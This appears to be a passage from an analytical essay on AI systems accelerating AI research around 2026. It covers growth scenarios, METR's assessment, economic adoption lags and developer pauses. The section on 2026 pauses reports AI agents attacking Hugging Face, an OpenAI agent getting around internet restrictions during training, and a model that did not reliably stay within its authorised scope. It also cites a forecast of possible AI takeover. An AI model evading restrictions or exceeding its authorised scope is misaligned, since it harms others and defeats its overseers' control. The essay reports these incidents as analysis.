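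A doubled pace fits the explosive case in the table above and a one-off gain equally well. In the explosive case, if a = 1, b = 0.5 and A triples in a year, the growth rate is multiplied by the square root of 3, or about 1.7. But the gain could be one-off because Anthropic's researchers went from weak assistants to good ones in about a year, and they cannot do that again unless the next assistants are better by a similar margin. The pace in 2027 should help to distinguish the two cases. In the explosive case it would rise again even without faster growth in staff and chips, whereas after a one-off gain it would level off or fall.

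METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but it had changed its mind several times and had little confidence in this conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The comparison is loose, because the scenario's speedups apply only to algorithms, while METR measured the improvement of whole models. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is based on world output, which had not changed noticeably.

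### From better models to more output

Using AI to speed up AI research could make AI much better at some things without making it equally useful everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. A laboratory can test a faster training method within hours, and AI can learn from the result, but checking whether a hospital has organised its wards well takes longer. Algorithms and mathematics could therefore advance rapidly while AI improves slowly at less orderly work, unless the research also produces a better way for AI to learn from little experience.

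Faster research produces models sooner, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the time firms take to adopt them. Suppose a laboratory completes a model in one year instead of two, and firms then need five years to reorganise around it. The economic effect arrives after six years instead of seven. It would arrive much sooner only if the model could do the reorganising itself, so a very fast economic takeoff would require AI that can act as a drop-in worker as well as AI that speeds up research. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes recursive self-improvement seriously but denies that any milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

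Slow adoption could slow AI research, because laboratories pay for chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect more revenue later. Local opposition to data centres can also slow it, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 data centre projects cancelled in the United States in the first three months of 2026. The loop does not depend on customers at first, but it probably will eventually if it needs ever more computing.

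### Pauses in 2026

Developers can also decide to slow down. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It held its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported that OpenAI then said it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools.

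Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A laboratory can still use a shelved model for research. The September pause was more relevant to the feedback loop because it also covered running the models with tools, which an AI researcher needs.

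These decisions show that a laboratory can interrupt its own progress, at least for a few weeks after a serious incident. They did not obviously slow Anthropic overall, which completed training runs for two more internal models between August and October. A longer pause would probably need agreement between rivals. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

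A company that paused alone would also fall further behind if the loop sped up. In the explosive case, a two-week pause during the first doubling puts the company about 4% of a doubling behind a rival. During the sixth, the same pause puts it more than a fifth of a doubling behind, so the pressure to continue would be greatest when there was least time to check each new model.
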